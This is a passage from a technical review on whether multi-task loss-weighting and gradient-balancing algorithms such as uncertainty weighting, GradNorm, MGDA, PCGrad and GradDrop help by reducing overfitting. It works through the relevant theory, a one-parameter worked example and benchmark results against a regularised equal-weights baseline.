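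These theorems cover only linear models and networks so wide that their features hardly change, so they do not settle the matter for joint training. In networks that wide, joint training also gains nothing from a shared encoder. When the encoder does learn its features, a heavily weighted task could shape them first, and the other tasks would then build on those features. Byrd and Lipton's networks did learn features, but for one task with one output, so their results are only suggestive for several heads on one encoder.

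Comparisons across network sizes are consistent with the theory. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier work in which weighting affected larger models less than smaller ones. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) compared eight ways of setting task weights, using the average percentage change in performance relative to single-task networks. On NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes, the best and worst methods differed by 13.0 points with SegNet, a fairly small network, but by only 3.4 and 3.1 with the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. On Cityscapes the difference fell from 92 points to about 6. Pretraining alone might explain the smaller differences, because the ResNets had already been trained on a large collection of other photographs and SegNet had not.

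### Why weights matter early

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* how weights can matter during training but not at the end. They trained a small network on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, the common digits from the rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it learned these distinctions more evenly, with balanced progress by step 70.

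They reproduce this in a model simple enough to solve. The network learns a set of distinctions, and the time it takes to learn distinction $i$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i\lambda_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the distinction shows up in the labels and $\lambda_i$ is the effect of the weights. With $R$ times as many examples in the common classes, $\sigma_i$ is about $\sqrt R$ times as large for distinctions among them as for distinctions among the rare ones. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size cancel this factor. The final solution is the same either way.

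Task weights can limit overfitting even in a network that could fit all the training data. All the tasks in a joint network usually stop training at the same step, although Caruana found that they begin to overfit at different times. If tasks have separate parameters and are trained by plain gradient descent with small steps, a task with half the weight gets as far in 1,000 steps as it otherwise would in 500. Lowering the weight of a task that overfits early is then much like stopping that task early. This works only if training stops at a suitable point and the low weight goes to a task that overfits early.

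### Weights that rise as training loss falls

Some balancing algorithms do the reverse. Uncertainty weighting, which Kendall and colleagues proposed in their street-scene paper, gives each task a trainable number $\sigma_k$ that represents the noise in its labels. For a task with squared error, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_k^2}L_k+\log\sigma_k .$$

A noisy task should get a large $\sigma_k$ and hence a low weight, and the logarithm keeps $\sigma_k$ from growing without limit. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_k$ to zero gives

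$$-\frac{L_k}{\sigma_k^3}+\frac{1}{\sigma_k}=0,\qquad \sigma_k^2=L_k,\qquad \text{weight}=\frac{1}{2\sigma_k^2}=\frac{1}{2L_k}.$$

Kirchdorfer and colleagues derive a weight of $1/(2L_k)$ for cross-entropy and $1/L_k$ for absolute error, where $L_k$ is the training loss on task $k$. As that loss falls from 1 to 0.01, the cross-entropy weight rises from 0.5 to 50.

This formula has the advantage that a change of units doesn't affect the encoder or the heads, because it multiplies the loss and the divisor by the same factor. But $L_k$ is the training loss, so a network that memorises noisy labels brings it close to zero, and the formula then gives the task the same weight as one with almost noiseless labels. Substituting the best $\sigma_k$ into the objective leaves $\tfrac12\log L_k$ plus a constant, so reducing a loss from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the objective as much as reducing it from 1 to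 0.5. The logarithm has no lower limit, so if the network can memorise a task, fitting it more closely always lowers the objective further. The higher weight also weakens weight decay. If each task has its own parameters, raising a task's weight from 0.5 to 50 reduces the effective penalty by a factor of 100, just when the task is starting to overfit.

In practice the trained $\sigma_k$ lags behind its best value. On NYUv2, Kirchdorfer and colleagues found that the weights took about 100 of the 400 passes through the data to recover from a poor starting value. The lag did not prevent overfitting on CelebA, the face dataset with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The table gives the average test error and which of the 100 passes had the best validation score.

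| Method | Test error (per cent) | Best pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 9.24 | not reported |
| Equal weights | 9.00 | 33 |
| Uncertainty weighting | 9.26 | 6 |
| IMTL-L, which learns weights that make all weighted losses equal | 9.18 | 5 |
| UW-SO, the new method | 8.95 | 61 |

Uncertainty weighting and IMTL-L both aim for weights close to the inverse of the training loss, and the validation score peaked almost immediately with both. Uncertainty weighting drove the training loss nearly to zero for most attributes. It put much of the total weight on a few attributes, including baldness, for which the test loss rose after the fifth pass. Equal weights did better on average. On this dataset, a standard balancing algorithm increased overfitting, which is the opposite of what the balancing claim predicts.

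All these networks used Adam, so the high weights probably had most of their effect through the encoder and by weakening weight decay. The tuned settings are slight evidence of weakened decay. The tuned weight decay was 0.001 for uncertainty weighting, the largest value tested, and 0.0001 for equal weights. However, it was zero for IMTL-L, which should also weaken weight decay.

UW-SO also starts from the inverse of the training loss, but passes it through a softmax, which makes the weights sum to 1:

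$$w_k=\frac{\exp\!\big(1/(L_kT)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\!\big(1/(L_jT)\big)} .$$

In UW-SO, a larger temperature $T$ makes the task weights more even. On CelebA the best value was 100, and UW-SO reached a lower test loss than uncertainty weighting on 34 of the 40 attributes. At $T = 100$, a task with a loss of 0.01 gets only 2.7 times the weight of a task with a loss of 1, whereas weighting by the plain inverse of the loss would give it 100 times the weight. But if the smaller loss fell to 0.001, the ratio would rise to about 22,000, compared with 1,000 under the plain inverse. UW-SO therefore avoids favouring memorised tasks only while training losses stay well above roughly $1/T$.

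The same study offers some evidence against regularisation as the main explanation for differences between weighting methods. Changing weight decay, at least for values up to 0.0001, affected the results much less than changing the learning rate. If the methods differed mainly in how well they limited overfitting, one might expect weight decay to matter more. But all the networks in the tuned comparison also used early stopping, which may have limited overfitting enough that weight decay had little further effect.

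### Choosing weights by validation loss

Data held out from training can show when a task has begun to overfit. *Multi-Objective Meta Learning* (2021) splits each task's data into a training part and a validation part and looks for task weights $\alpha$ that solve

$$\min_\alpha\ \big(L_1^{\text{val}}(\theta(\alpha)),\dots,L_K^{\text{val}}(\theta(\alpha))\big),$$

where $\theta(\alpha)$ is the network that training with weights $\alpha$ produces. A task that the network memorises has a low training loss but a high validation loss, so this criterion has no reason to raise its weight. In the example of the two means, validation loss is lowest on average at the best weight of 0.355, while training loss is lowest at 1.

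Validation data are also noisy, and tasks that overfit tend to have little data to spare. In the example, distinguishing the best weight from equal weights would take roughly 600 validation samples for task 1, because with fewer samples the noise in the comparison exceeds the difference. The difference between the best weight and training on task 1 alone is much larger, but detecting it would still take about 30 validation samples, six times as many as task 1 has for training.

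People usually choose fixed weights in a grid search by validation score, so the choice draws on information about overfitting that uncertainty weighting never receives. When tuned fixed weights match or beat a balancing algorithm on test data, this information may be part of the reason. Choosing weights on validation data is also a form of explicit regularisation, at least when the purpose is to limit overfitting.

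### The price of avoiding conflict

MGDA, the multi-gradient descent algorithm, is a gradient-balancing method that chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \Big\lVert\sum_k\lambda_k\nabla L_k\Big\rVert\quad\text{with }\lambda_k\ge0,\ \sum_k\lambda_k=1 .$$

Unless the network is already at a Pareto-stationary point, a small step along the resulting direction lowers every task's training loss. In *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) studied how this can worsen performance on test data. They measured a network's distance from Pareto stationarity over all possible examples, and split it into the distance on the training data (optimisation error) and the difference between the two distances (generalisation error). They analysed the MoDo algorithm, in which a step size $\gamma$ controls how fast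 the task weights can change. At $\gamma=0$ the weights are fixed, and at large $\gamma$ the algorithm behaves like MGDA.

To bound the generalisation error, they replaced one training example and worked out how much the gradients at the final parameters could change. If the weights depend on the training gradients, the replaced example can affect the network through the weights as well as directly. With $n$ training examples and the best number of steps for each case, the bounds on the total error shrink at these rates:

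| Training losses | Fixed weights | Slowly changing weights | Weights that change fast enough to avoid conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex (with a minimum curvature) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ |
| Not convex, as in neural networks | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/6}$ | $n^{-1/10}$ |

Halving a bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ takes four times as much data. At $n^{-1/6}$ it takes 64 times as much, and at $n^{-1/10}$ about 1,000 times. Avoiding conflict therefore has a drawback in both settings. With strongly convex losses, the better generalisation guarantee no longer holds when the weights change quickly. Without convexity, the bound on generalisation error after $T$ steps is $\sqrt{T/n}$ for both fixed and changing weights, and the drawback comes from optimisation. Limiting overfitting then requires stopping early with either kind of weights.

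The analysis doesn't support the idea that changing task weights during training regularises, since none of its bounds is better for changing weights than for fixed ones. It doesn't refute the idea either, because a worse upper bound doesn't prove a worse network, and a small gradient on the population doesn't guarantee a low test loss. In the paper's two-task example, MGDA reached the Pareto front of the training losses from every starting point, while fixed weights got stuck from some of them. Yet MGDA's solution could have a higher test loss than the point where fixed weights got stuck. With a carefully tuned $\gamma$, MoDo reached the training front at a point that also did well on test data.

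*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, with two tasks, MGDA's direction is most sensitive to noise when the tasks' gradients are almost identical. An error of size $\varepsilon$ in the measured gradients can then change the direction by an amount proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. When the gradients are clearly different, the change is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. The paper's method uses MGDA only when the gradients are clearly different and otherwise returns to fixed weights, which sacrifices little because nearly identical gradients hardly conflict. The paper proves a faster rate of convergence to Pareto stationarity on the training data than was previously guaranteed for MGDA with sampled gradients. This improves optimisation,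 but the proof gives no bound on overfitting.

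## How balancing algorithms might regularise: early stopping and noise

Designers of balancing algorithms sometimes say that their methods reduce overfitting, but they rarely explain how. Kurin and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Some algorithms can halt before the summed training loss reaches its minimum, which resembles early stopping. Others add noise to training, which may lead the network to solutions that generalise better. Both effects are real, but neither necessarily reduces overfitting.

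### What the designers claimed

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, report that their algorithm reduces overfitting compared with single-task networks, fixed weights and other balancing algorithms. GradNorm slows down tasks that are learning quickly. It divides each task's current loss by its initial loss, compares the result with the average over tasks to get a relative value $r_k$, and adjusts the task weights so that

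$$\lVert w_k\nabla L_k\rVert\;\approx\;\bar G\,r_k^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\bar G$ is the average length of the weighted gradients in the last shared layer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the algorithm evens out the tasks' progress.

In the main experiment, a network predicted depth, the direction each surface faces (its normal) and the key points of a room's layout from 90,000 indoor images. GradNorm lowered the weight on depth from 1 to less than 0.10. The training loss on depth ended much higher than with equal weights, yet the test error was about 5 per cent lower. Chen and colleagues take this as a clear sign of regularisation. One would expect this pattern from less overfitting, not from better optimisation.

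Their own control shows that much of the gain does not depend on changing the weights during training. They averaged each task's weight over a GradNorm run and trained a new network with the weights fixed at those averages. The test errors were:

| Network | Weights | Depth | Key points | Normals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 million parameters | Equal | 0.658 | 8.39 | 0.155 |
| | Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.638 | 7.69 | 0.137 |
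| | GradNorm | 0.629 | 7.73 | 0.139 |
| 15 million parameters | Equal | 0.697 | 7.80 | 0.172 |
| | Fixed at GradNorm's averages | 0.695 | 7.63 | 0.156 |
| | GradNorm | 0.663 | 7.32 | 0.155 |

In the larger network, the fixed weights gave about two thirds of GradNorm's improvement on depth and slightly exceeded its improvement on the other tasks. In the smaller network, they gave nearly all of the improvement on normals, a third on key points and almost none on depth. So GradNorm probably does regularise here, but in the larger network well-chosen fixed weights would have most of the same effect.

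Chen, Luong and colleagues (2020) remark in *Just Pick a Sign* that GradDrop, which randomly discards conflicting parts of the task gradients, overfits less on CelebA. They suggest that it rejects weak minima of the loss. Lin and colleagues claim that random task weights improve generalisation by helping a network escape sharp minima, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply.

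Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, designed PCGrad to improve optimisation when conflicting gradients slow training. They prove that one PCGrad step can lower the summed loss more than an equal-weights step when the gradients conflict strongly enough and the loss curves sharply. The theorem requires a learning rate of at least $2/L$, where $L$ limits how fast the gradient of the summed loss can change. Their proof that PCGrad converges requires a learning rate of at most $1/L$, so the two results never apply at the same learning rate. At $2/L$ and above, ordinary gradient descent may overshoot, and lowering the learning rate might help as much as PCGrad.

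### Where the algorithms can halt

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of task $k$'s loss with respect to the shared parameters. With equal weights, gradient descent converges only where the $g_k$ sum to zero.

MGDA, which steps along the shortest weighted average of the gradients, can stop at any Pareto-stationary point. Every point where training with equal weights can stop is Pareto-stationary, because the plain average of the gradients is zero there, but there are many other Pareto-stationary points.

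Sener and Koltun, who brought MGDA to deep networks, proposed a version that needs less computation because it chooses the weights from the gradients at the encoder's output. This version can halt at fewer points, because the tasks' gradients must cancel on each image in the batch, not just in total. Kurin and colleagues used it in their image experiments, so the original algorithm's halting set somewhat overstates how easily the one they tested can stop.

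IMTL, short for impartial multi-task learning, looks for a combined gradient that favours no task. Its gradient-balancing part chooses $g=\sum_k\alpha_kg_k$ so that

$$g^\top\frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert}=g^\top\frac{g_k}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\ \text{ for every task }k,\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k=1 .$$

The coefficients $\alpha_k$ can be negative. Kurin and colleagues show that IMTL can stop wherever some combination of the normalised gradients, with coefficients that sum to 1, is zero. These points include every Pareto-stationary point, but also some where all the losses could still fall. Suppose three tasks share two parameters and their gradients point at angles of 0, 30 and 60 degrees. A small step opposite the 30-degree gradient would lower all three losses. But the only vector in the plane with the same projection onto three different directions is zero, so IMTL stops. Stopping at such a point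 requires the gradients to be linearly dependent, which is much less likely with millions of shared parameters and few tasks.

PCGrad removes conflicts between pairs of gradients. For each task it starts with $h=g_k$ and goes through the other tasks in random order. Whenever $h^\top g_j<0$, it makes the replacement

$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{h^\top g_j}{\lVert g_j\rVert^2}\,g_j ,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that points against $g_j$. The update uses the sum of the resulting vectors. For two conflicting tasks with normalised gradients $u_1$ and $u_2$ and cosine similarity $-c$, this sum is

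$$\big(\lVert g_1\rVert+c\lVert g_2\rVert\big)u_1+\big(\lVert g_2\rVert+c\lVert g_1\rVert\big)u_2 .$$

If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, then $c=1$ and $u_2=-u_1$, and the two terms cancel whatever the gradients' lengths. PCGrad with two tasks can therefore halt at any such point, as well as at the stationary points of equal weights.

### A worked example

In a simple example, two tasks share one parameter $x$ and have training losses $(x-1)^2$ and $4(x+1)^2$. The losses sum to $5(x+0.6)^2+3.2$, so training with equal weights converges to $x=-0.6$, where the summed loss is 3.2. The gradients, $2(x-1)$ and $8(x+1)$, have opposite signs everywhere between $-1$ and $1$, so every point in that interval is Pareto-stationary.

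At $x=3$ the gradients are 4 and 32. MGDA uses the smaller one, which belongs to the first task, and continues to use that task's gradient as $x$ decreases. With small steps it approaches $x=1$, where that gradient is zero, and stops there with a summed loss of 16.

Above $x=1$, the task gradients have the same sign, so PCGrad follows their sum. Its first step below $x=1$ enters the interval where the signs differ. With only one parameter, removing the conflicting part of a gradient removes all of it, so the update is zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, PCGrad stops at $x\approx0.95$ with a summed loss of 15.2.

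The halting point also depends on the starting point:

| Algorithm | Final $x$ from $x=3$ | Summed loss | Final $x$ from $x=-3$ | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −0.6 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 3.2 |
| MGDA | 1 | 16 | −1 | 4 |
| PCGrad | 0.95 | 15.2 | −0.96 | 3.85 |

With a single parameter, conflicting gradients are always exactly opposite, which exaggerates the problem for PCGrad. Chen and colleagues saw this in *Just Pick a Sign*, where PCGrad did not train at all on a one-dimensional test problem. Yu and colleagues argue that PCGrad is unlikely to halt in practice, because gradients computed on small batches are noisy and rarely exactly opposite.

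Adding a second parameter shows why their argument has merit. At $x=0$ the gradients are $-2$ and 8, and PCGrad is stuck. Suppose batch noise gives the first task a gradient of 2 in another shared parameter, so that the gradients are $(-2,2)$ and $(8,0)$. PCGrad's update becomes $(4,6)$, and $x$ moves at two thirds of its speed under equal weights. If the noise is $-2$ instead, the update is $(4,-6)$, so movement in the second parameter cancels out over time while $x$ keeps falling. MGDA still barely moves $x$, because its shortest average is about $(0.31,1.54)$, whereas the plain average has 3 in the first coordinate.

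The difference agrees with Kurin and colleagues' results on CelebA, where MGDA and IMTL ended furthest from a stationary point of the summed loss. Real networks therefore do stop short of the training optimum, at least with these two algorithms.

### Whether halting early helps

Ordinary early stopping halts training based on a validation score. MGDA, IMTL and PCGrad instead halt because of a relation between training gradients, which may be unrelated to when overfitting begins.

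In the worked example, suppose the summed test loss has the same shape as the summed training loss but reaches its minimum at a different $x$. Halting at 1 then gives a lower test loss than continuing to $-0.6$ only if the test minimum is above 0.2. Halting at $-1$, as MGDA does from the other side, gives a lower test loss than $-0.6$ only if the test minimum is below $-0.8$. These conditions cannot both hold, so if halting helps from one starting point, it hurts from the other. Training with equal weights from $x=3$ also passes $x=1$ on the way to $-0.6$, so early stopping on a validation set could capture any benefit of stopping there.

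MGDA halts at $x=1$ because the first task has reached its lowest training loss, and a single zero gradient makes the shortest weighted average of the gradients zero. A large network trained with MGDA could therefore stop updating its encoder once it has memorised one task, which is too late to prevent overfitting on that task and may be before the encoder has learned enough about the others. Implementations usually rescale the gradients before choosing the weights, which changes how soon the encoder stops. The heads keep training after that, and can keep overfitting.

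Kurin and colleagues draw the comparison with early stopping because of the well-known link between incomplete optimisation and reduced overfitting. This makes their explanation plausible, but their propositions only compare the sets of points where the algorithms can stop. They do not prove that the additional points have lower test error, or that training usually ends at one of them.

CAGrad is evidence against halting as a general explanation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, designed it partly to avoid stopping at arbitrary Pareto-stationary points. With $g_0$ for the average gradient, CAGrad chooses the update $d$ that solves

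$$\max_d\,\min_k\ g_k^\top d\qquad\text{subject to }\lVert d-g_0\rVert\le c\,\lVert g_0\rVert .$$

It looks for the direction that most helps the worst-off task without moving too far from the average gradient. At $c=0$ this is gradient descent with equal weights, and as $c$ grows it approaches MGDA. For any $c<1$ and a small enough learning rate, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\lVert\nabla L_0(\theta_t)\rVert^2\le\frac{2\,(L_0(\theta_0)-L_0^*)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)},$$

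where $L_0$ is the average loss, $L_0^*$ its lowest possible value and $\eta$ the learning rate. The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of steps, so the gradient of the average loss has to approach zero. In the worked example, CAGrad reaches $x=-0.6$ from either side.

CAGrad has no additional halting points, yet Liu and colleagues report better results for it than for MGDA and PCGrad. Lin and colleagues found the same order on NYUv2, where CAGrad improved on equal weights by 1.36 per cent on average and MGDA by 0.38 per cent, while PCGrad did slightly worse than equal weights. If halting away from the optimum were the main source of the gains, CAGrad should do worse than the other two. However, the guarantee applies to long training. With $c=0.5$, CAGrad takes only half-length steps in the part of the example where the tasks conflict, so it could end a short training run with a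 higher training loss than equal weights.

### Random task weights

The simplest algorithm that adds noise is random loss weighting, which Lin and colleagues proposed as a baseline for other balancing algorithms. At every step it draws a number $z_k$ for each task from a standard normal distribution and sets

$$w_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

It then takes an ordinary step on the weighted loss and draws new weights for the next step. A variant, random gradient weighting, applies the weights only to the encoder.

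All the $z_k$ come from the same distribution, so every task has the same average weight, which must be $1/K$ because the $K$ weights always sum to 1. At any given parameters, the expected gradient is therefore the gradient of the average loss, as with equal weights. In the worked example, the gradients at $x=-0.6$ are $-3.2$ and $3.2$. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a combined gradient of $-1.28$, and the equally likely weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give $1.28$. Random weighting therefore keeps pushing $x$ back and forth around the point where training with equal weights would settle.

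This hinders optimisation. For strongly convex losses, Lin and colleagues' first theorem bounds the squared distance from the optimum that remains in the long run. The bound is $K$ times as large for random weights as for equal weights, which is a factor of 40 on CelebA.

Their second theorem is the one that Kurin and colleagues cite as showing that random weighting reduces overfitting. It writes each step as a step on the average loss plus noise $\xi$ with mean zero and a size limited by $r$. It also assumes that there is a local minimum $\theta_*$ such that, for every task,

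$$\big\langle\nabla\,\mathbb E_\xi\big[L_k(\varphi-\eta\xi)\big],\ \varphi-\theta_*\big\rangle\ \ge\ c_k\lVert\varphi-\theta_*\rVert^2 .$$

In words, after averaging over the noise, every task's loss must slope towards the same point. The theorem then says that after enough steps, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\varphi-\theta_*\rVert^2\le\frac{2\beta}{\rho\,\delta},\qquad \beta=\eta^2r^2(1+\eta M)^2,\quad \rho=2\eta c-\eta^2M^2 .$$

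Here $\varphi$ is the position after one further noise-free step, $c$ is the smallest of the $c_k$, and $M$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradients change.

This result bounds the distance to a local minimum of the training loss and does not involve test error. It also covers equal weights, with a smaller $r$ that makes the bound tighter. Doubling the noise quadruples the bound. The assumption also fits conflicting tasks poorly. In the worked example, one loss slopes towards 1 and the other towards $-1$, so no $\theta_*$ satisfies the assumption for both, although the proof needs it only for the average loss.

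A remark after the theorem connects the noise to overfitting. Noise in effect blurs the loss surface, so narrow minima disappear while wide ones survive. Random weights add noise, so they should make the network more likely to end in a wide minimum, and wide minima may generalise better. Each step is reasonable, but Lin and colleagues prove only part of the argument. They show that the upper limit on the noise is higher with random weights. The average squared noise is also higher, because the weights are drawn independently of the batch. Whether the network then finds a wider minimum, and whether that minimum generalises better, are empirical questions.

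Their test scores give the idea some support. The table shows accuracy in per cent, or the F1 score for parts of speech, averaged over tasks.

| Dataset | Equal weights | Random loss weights | Random gradient weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 162,770 training images | 90.70 | 90.73 | 90.00 |
| Recognising paraphrases in four languages | 90.00 | 90.25 | 90.06 |
| Labelling parts of speech in four languages | 90.53 | 90.90 | 91.16 |
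| Office-31, 4,110 images in all | 91.85 | 92.38 | 92.55 |
| Office-Home, 15,500 images in all | 76.41 | 77.52 | 78.07 |

The largest gains are on the two small collections of object photographs, where a regulariser should matter most. The CelebA results fit this explanation less well. Random gradient weighting scored lowest of the fifteen methods that Lin and colleagues compared there, even though it applies the same kind of random weights to the encoder as random loss weighting does. If noise in the encoder reliably helped, random gradient weighting should not have scored 0.7 points below equal weights.

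### PCGrad as random reweighting

PCGrad also changes the task weights at random when there are more than two tasks. Each time it removes a conflict, it adds a positive multiple of another task's gradient, so the final update is a weighted sum of the original gradients in which every weight is at least 1. With two tasks, the gradients determine the weights, so the only randomness comes from the choice of batch. For example, gradients of $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$ give weights of 1.25 and 3.

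With three tasks, the order of the projections matters. Suppose the gradients are $(2,0)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-2)$. If PCGrad projects the first gradient against the second and then the third, the result is $(0.4,-0.2)$, and the second and third tasks gain 1.0 and 0.6 in weight. In the other order, the result is $(0.4,0.4)$, and the gains are 1.2 and 0.4. PCGrad picks the order at random, so the weights vary even for the same batch.

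Kurin and colleagues conclude that PCGrad has much in common with random loss weighting. The resemblance is only partial, because PCGrad's weights do not average out to equal weights. They show that the extra weight task $i$ receives through task $j$ can be as large as $\lVert g_j\rVert/\lVert g_i\rVert$, so tasks with small gradients can gain the most. This systematic preference changes which solution training moves towards, and the theory of mean-zero noise doesn't apply to it. The random order also can't explain anything PCGrad does on benchmarks with two tasks, such as the version of Cityscapes with only pixel labels and depth.

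### GradDrop and the signs of the gradients

GradDrop comes closer to pure noise. It works on each coordinate separately, usually at the encoder's output. Let $p$ be the total size of the positive task gradients at a coordinate and $n$ the total size of the negative ones. GradDrop keeps only the positive gradients with probability

$$P=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\sum_kg_k}{\sum_k|g_k|}\right)=\frac{p}{p+n},$$

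and otherwise keeps only the negative ones. This amounts to giving each task a random weight of 0 or 1, drawn separately for each coordinate.

If two tasks have gradients of 7 and $-3$, then $P=0.7$. The result is 7 with probability 0.7 and $-3$ with probability 0.3, an average of 4, which is also the plain sum. In general the average is

$$\frac{p}{p+n}\,p-\frac{n}{p+n}\,n=p-n ,$$

and the variance works out at $pn$. GradDrop adds no noise where the tasks agree and the most where they are evenly opposed. Random loss weighting, by contrast, varies the step even when all the tasks agree. In many of their experiments Chen and colleagues also rescale the result to keep the overall length of the gradient constant, so the averages match only approximately.

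*Just Pick a Sign* gives as GradDrop's main theoretical property that its update is always zero only where every task's gradient is zero, which the paper calls a joint minimum. At $x=-0.6$ in the worked example, GradDrop moves by 3.2 times the learning rate in either direction with equal probability, and it never settles. At a learning rate of 0.01 it stays close to $-0.6$, with an average summed loss of about 3.23. GradDrop can halt at fewer points than equal weights, whereas MGDA can halt at more. If MGDA regularises because of those extra halting points, GradDrop has to regularise for a different reason.

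Kurin and colleagues prove that avoiding conflicting signs isn't necessary for this property, because leaving out whole tasks at random, regardless of their gradients, has it too. If the network can fit every task exactly, training with equal task weights also reaches a joint minimum when it reaches the lowest summed loss.

They then tested whether the signs matter in practice. Their control masks each entry of each task's gradient independently with a fixed probability, regardless of its sign. After they tuned that probability, the control closely matched GradDrop on CelebA, with no statistically relevant difference in most epochs. This suggests that GradDrop's effect there comes from random masking rather than from resolving conflicts.

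Chen and colleagues had run a related control, which keeps either the positive or the negative gradients with equal probability instead of favouring the larger side. It still removes conflicting signs, but doesn't take into account how far the tasks agree. The table shows its error on CelebA and its score on a vehicle-detection problem from the Waymo Open Dataset. In the Waymo problem, the network is trained on nine loss terms, and errors in a vehicle's heading lower the score.

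| Method | CelebA error (per cent, lower is better) | Vehicle detection in 3D (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.71 | 53.0 |
| Positive or negative with equal probability | 8.60 | 50.5 |
| GradDrop | 8.52 | 56.0 |

On CelebA, the control gave a little over half of GradDrop's improvement without tuning the masking, which fits the result of Kurin and colleagues. On vehicle detection, it did worse than the baseline, while GradDrop did clearly better. Noise alone may therefore explain GradDrop's improvement on CelebA, but the relative strength of positive and negative gradients seems to matter for detection. A control with a tuned masking probability might narrow the gap on detection, but Kurin and colleagues ran theirs only on CelebA.

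### Whether the noise limits overfitting

The noise from random task weights or masks is proportional to the task gradients, so it disappears once the network fits every task's training data exactly. Before then, it can still influence which exact fit the network reaches. The gradients grow quickly with distance from a sharp minimum, so a noisy step of moderate length can push the network out of it. This part of Lin and colleagues' argument could still hold in large networks, but the effect depends on the learning rate as well as the task weights.

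Tasks that cannot all be fitted at once, by contrast, still have large, opposed gradients at the optimum. The noise therefore persists unless the learning rate decays to zero, and it keeps the network from settling at the exact training optimum. This could prevent the network from fitting the last details of the training data, but it could equally leave useful patterns unlearned.

Even where the noise reduces overfitting, this benefit may not require several tasks. Smaller batches and dropout also make training noisier, with less computation. Chen and colleagues motivate GradDrop by comparing it with the noise of ordinary batch training. To show that a balancing algorithm offers a special kind of regularisation, an experiment would have to use smaller batches or dropout to add a similar amount of noise to training with equal weights, and still find a difference.

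## Benchmark comparisons with a well-regularised baseline

If balancing algorithms help mainly by reducing overfitting, their advantage should disappear once equal weighting has enough ordinary regularisation. Kurin and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks, and equal weighting performed about as well as the algorithms on all of them. Gama and Grassi later tried harder mixtures of tasks, where most of the algorithms they tested still clearly outperformed equal weighting. Reduced overfitting does not explain that advantage well, and fixed weights copied from the algorithms reproduced most of it.

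### Three image benchmarks

Kurin and colleagues compared equal weights with MGDA, IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop and two versions of random loss weighting, one drawing weights from a normal distribution and the other from a Dirichlet distribution. They used validation data to choose the best epoch of each run, then tested it on separate data. The papers that introduced IMTL, PCGrad, GradDrop and random weighting had reported validation scores, which makes it easier to overfit to the benchmark.

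On Multi-MNIST, where a network identifies two overlapping handwritten digits, the researchers used dropout at a rate of 0.5, and adding weight decay brought no further improvement. On CelebA, they tried three strengths of weight decay and added several dropout layers with rates from 0.25 to 0.5. On Cityscapes, where a network estimates depth and sorts pixels into seven classes, they held back a fifth of the training photographs for validation. The Multi-MNIST results are averages over ten runs, and the CelebA results are averages over three.

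| Method | Multi-MNIST accuracy (%) | CelebA accuracy (%) | Cityscapes pixel labels (% overlap) | Cityscapes depth error | Minutes per pass on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 94.76 | 90.90 | 70.12 | 0.0130 | 4.8 |
| IMTL | 94.87 | 90.93 | 69.67 | 0.0128 | 6.0 |
| MGDA | 94.78 | 90.22 | 69.99 | 0.0142 | 11.7 |
| GradDrop | 93.47 | 90.98 | 70.24 | 0.0129 | 5.0 |
| PCGrad | 94.79 | 90.93 | 70.25 | 0.0129 | 169 |
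| Random weights (Dirichlet) | 94.30 | 90.99 | 70.37 | 0.0131 | 5.1 |
| Random weights (normal) | 93.99 | 90.95 | 70.06 | 0.0130 | 5.1 |

No algorithm clearly beat equal weights. MGDA did clearly worse on CelebA and on depth, where its 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap with those of equal weights. The other algorithms all came within 0.1 points of equal weights on CelebA. Three runs are too few to rule out a real difference of that size, but such a difference would hardly justify PCGrad's extra training time. At these speeds, the 50 passes of a CelebA run take about four hours with equal weights and almost six days with PCGrad. On Cityscapes, where there were only two tasks, PCGrad took 30 per cent longer than equal weights.

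Equal weights also did better on CelebA than earlier papers had reported. Kurin and colleagues attribute this to their use of explicit regularisation. At least some of the algorithms' published advantage on this dataset therefore came from comparing them with a weak baseline.

### Robot tasks

The fourth benchmark, Meta-World, uses reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of labels. One network controls a simulated robot arm on either 10 or 50 tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a door. All the tasks share the whole network, so there are no task-specific heads.

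Earlier papers had found PCGrad better than equal weights here. Kurin and colleagues made training more stable by storing more past experience to learn from and changing how they rescaled the rewards. They also added weight decay to the part of the network that chooses actions. With these changes, equal weights matched the other methods on 10 tasks. On 50 tasks, PCGrad had a slightly higher average success rate, but the difference was not significant, and a PCGrad run took nine days, compared with 15 hours for equal weights. Every IMTL run crashed. Up to half of IMTL's task coefficients were negative, which reverses the gradients of those tasks.

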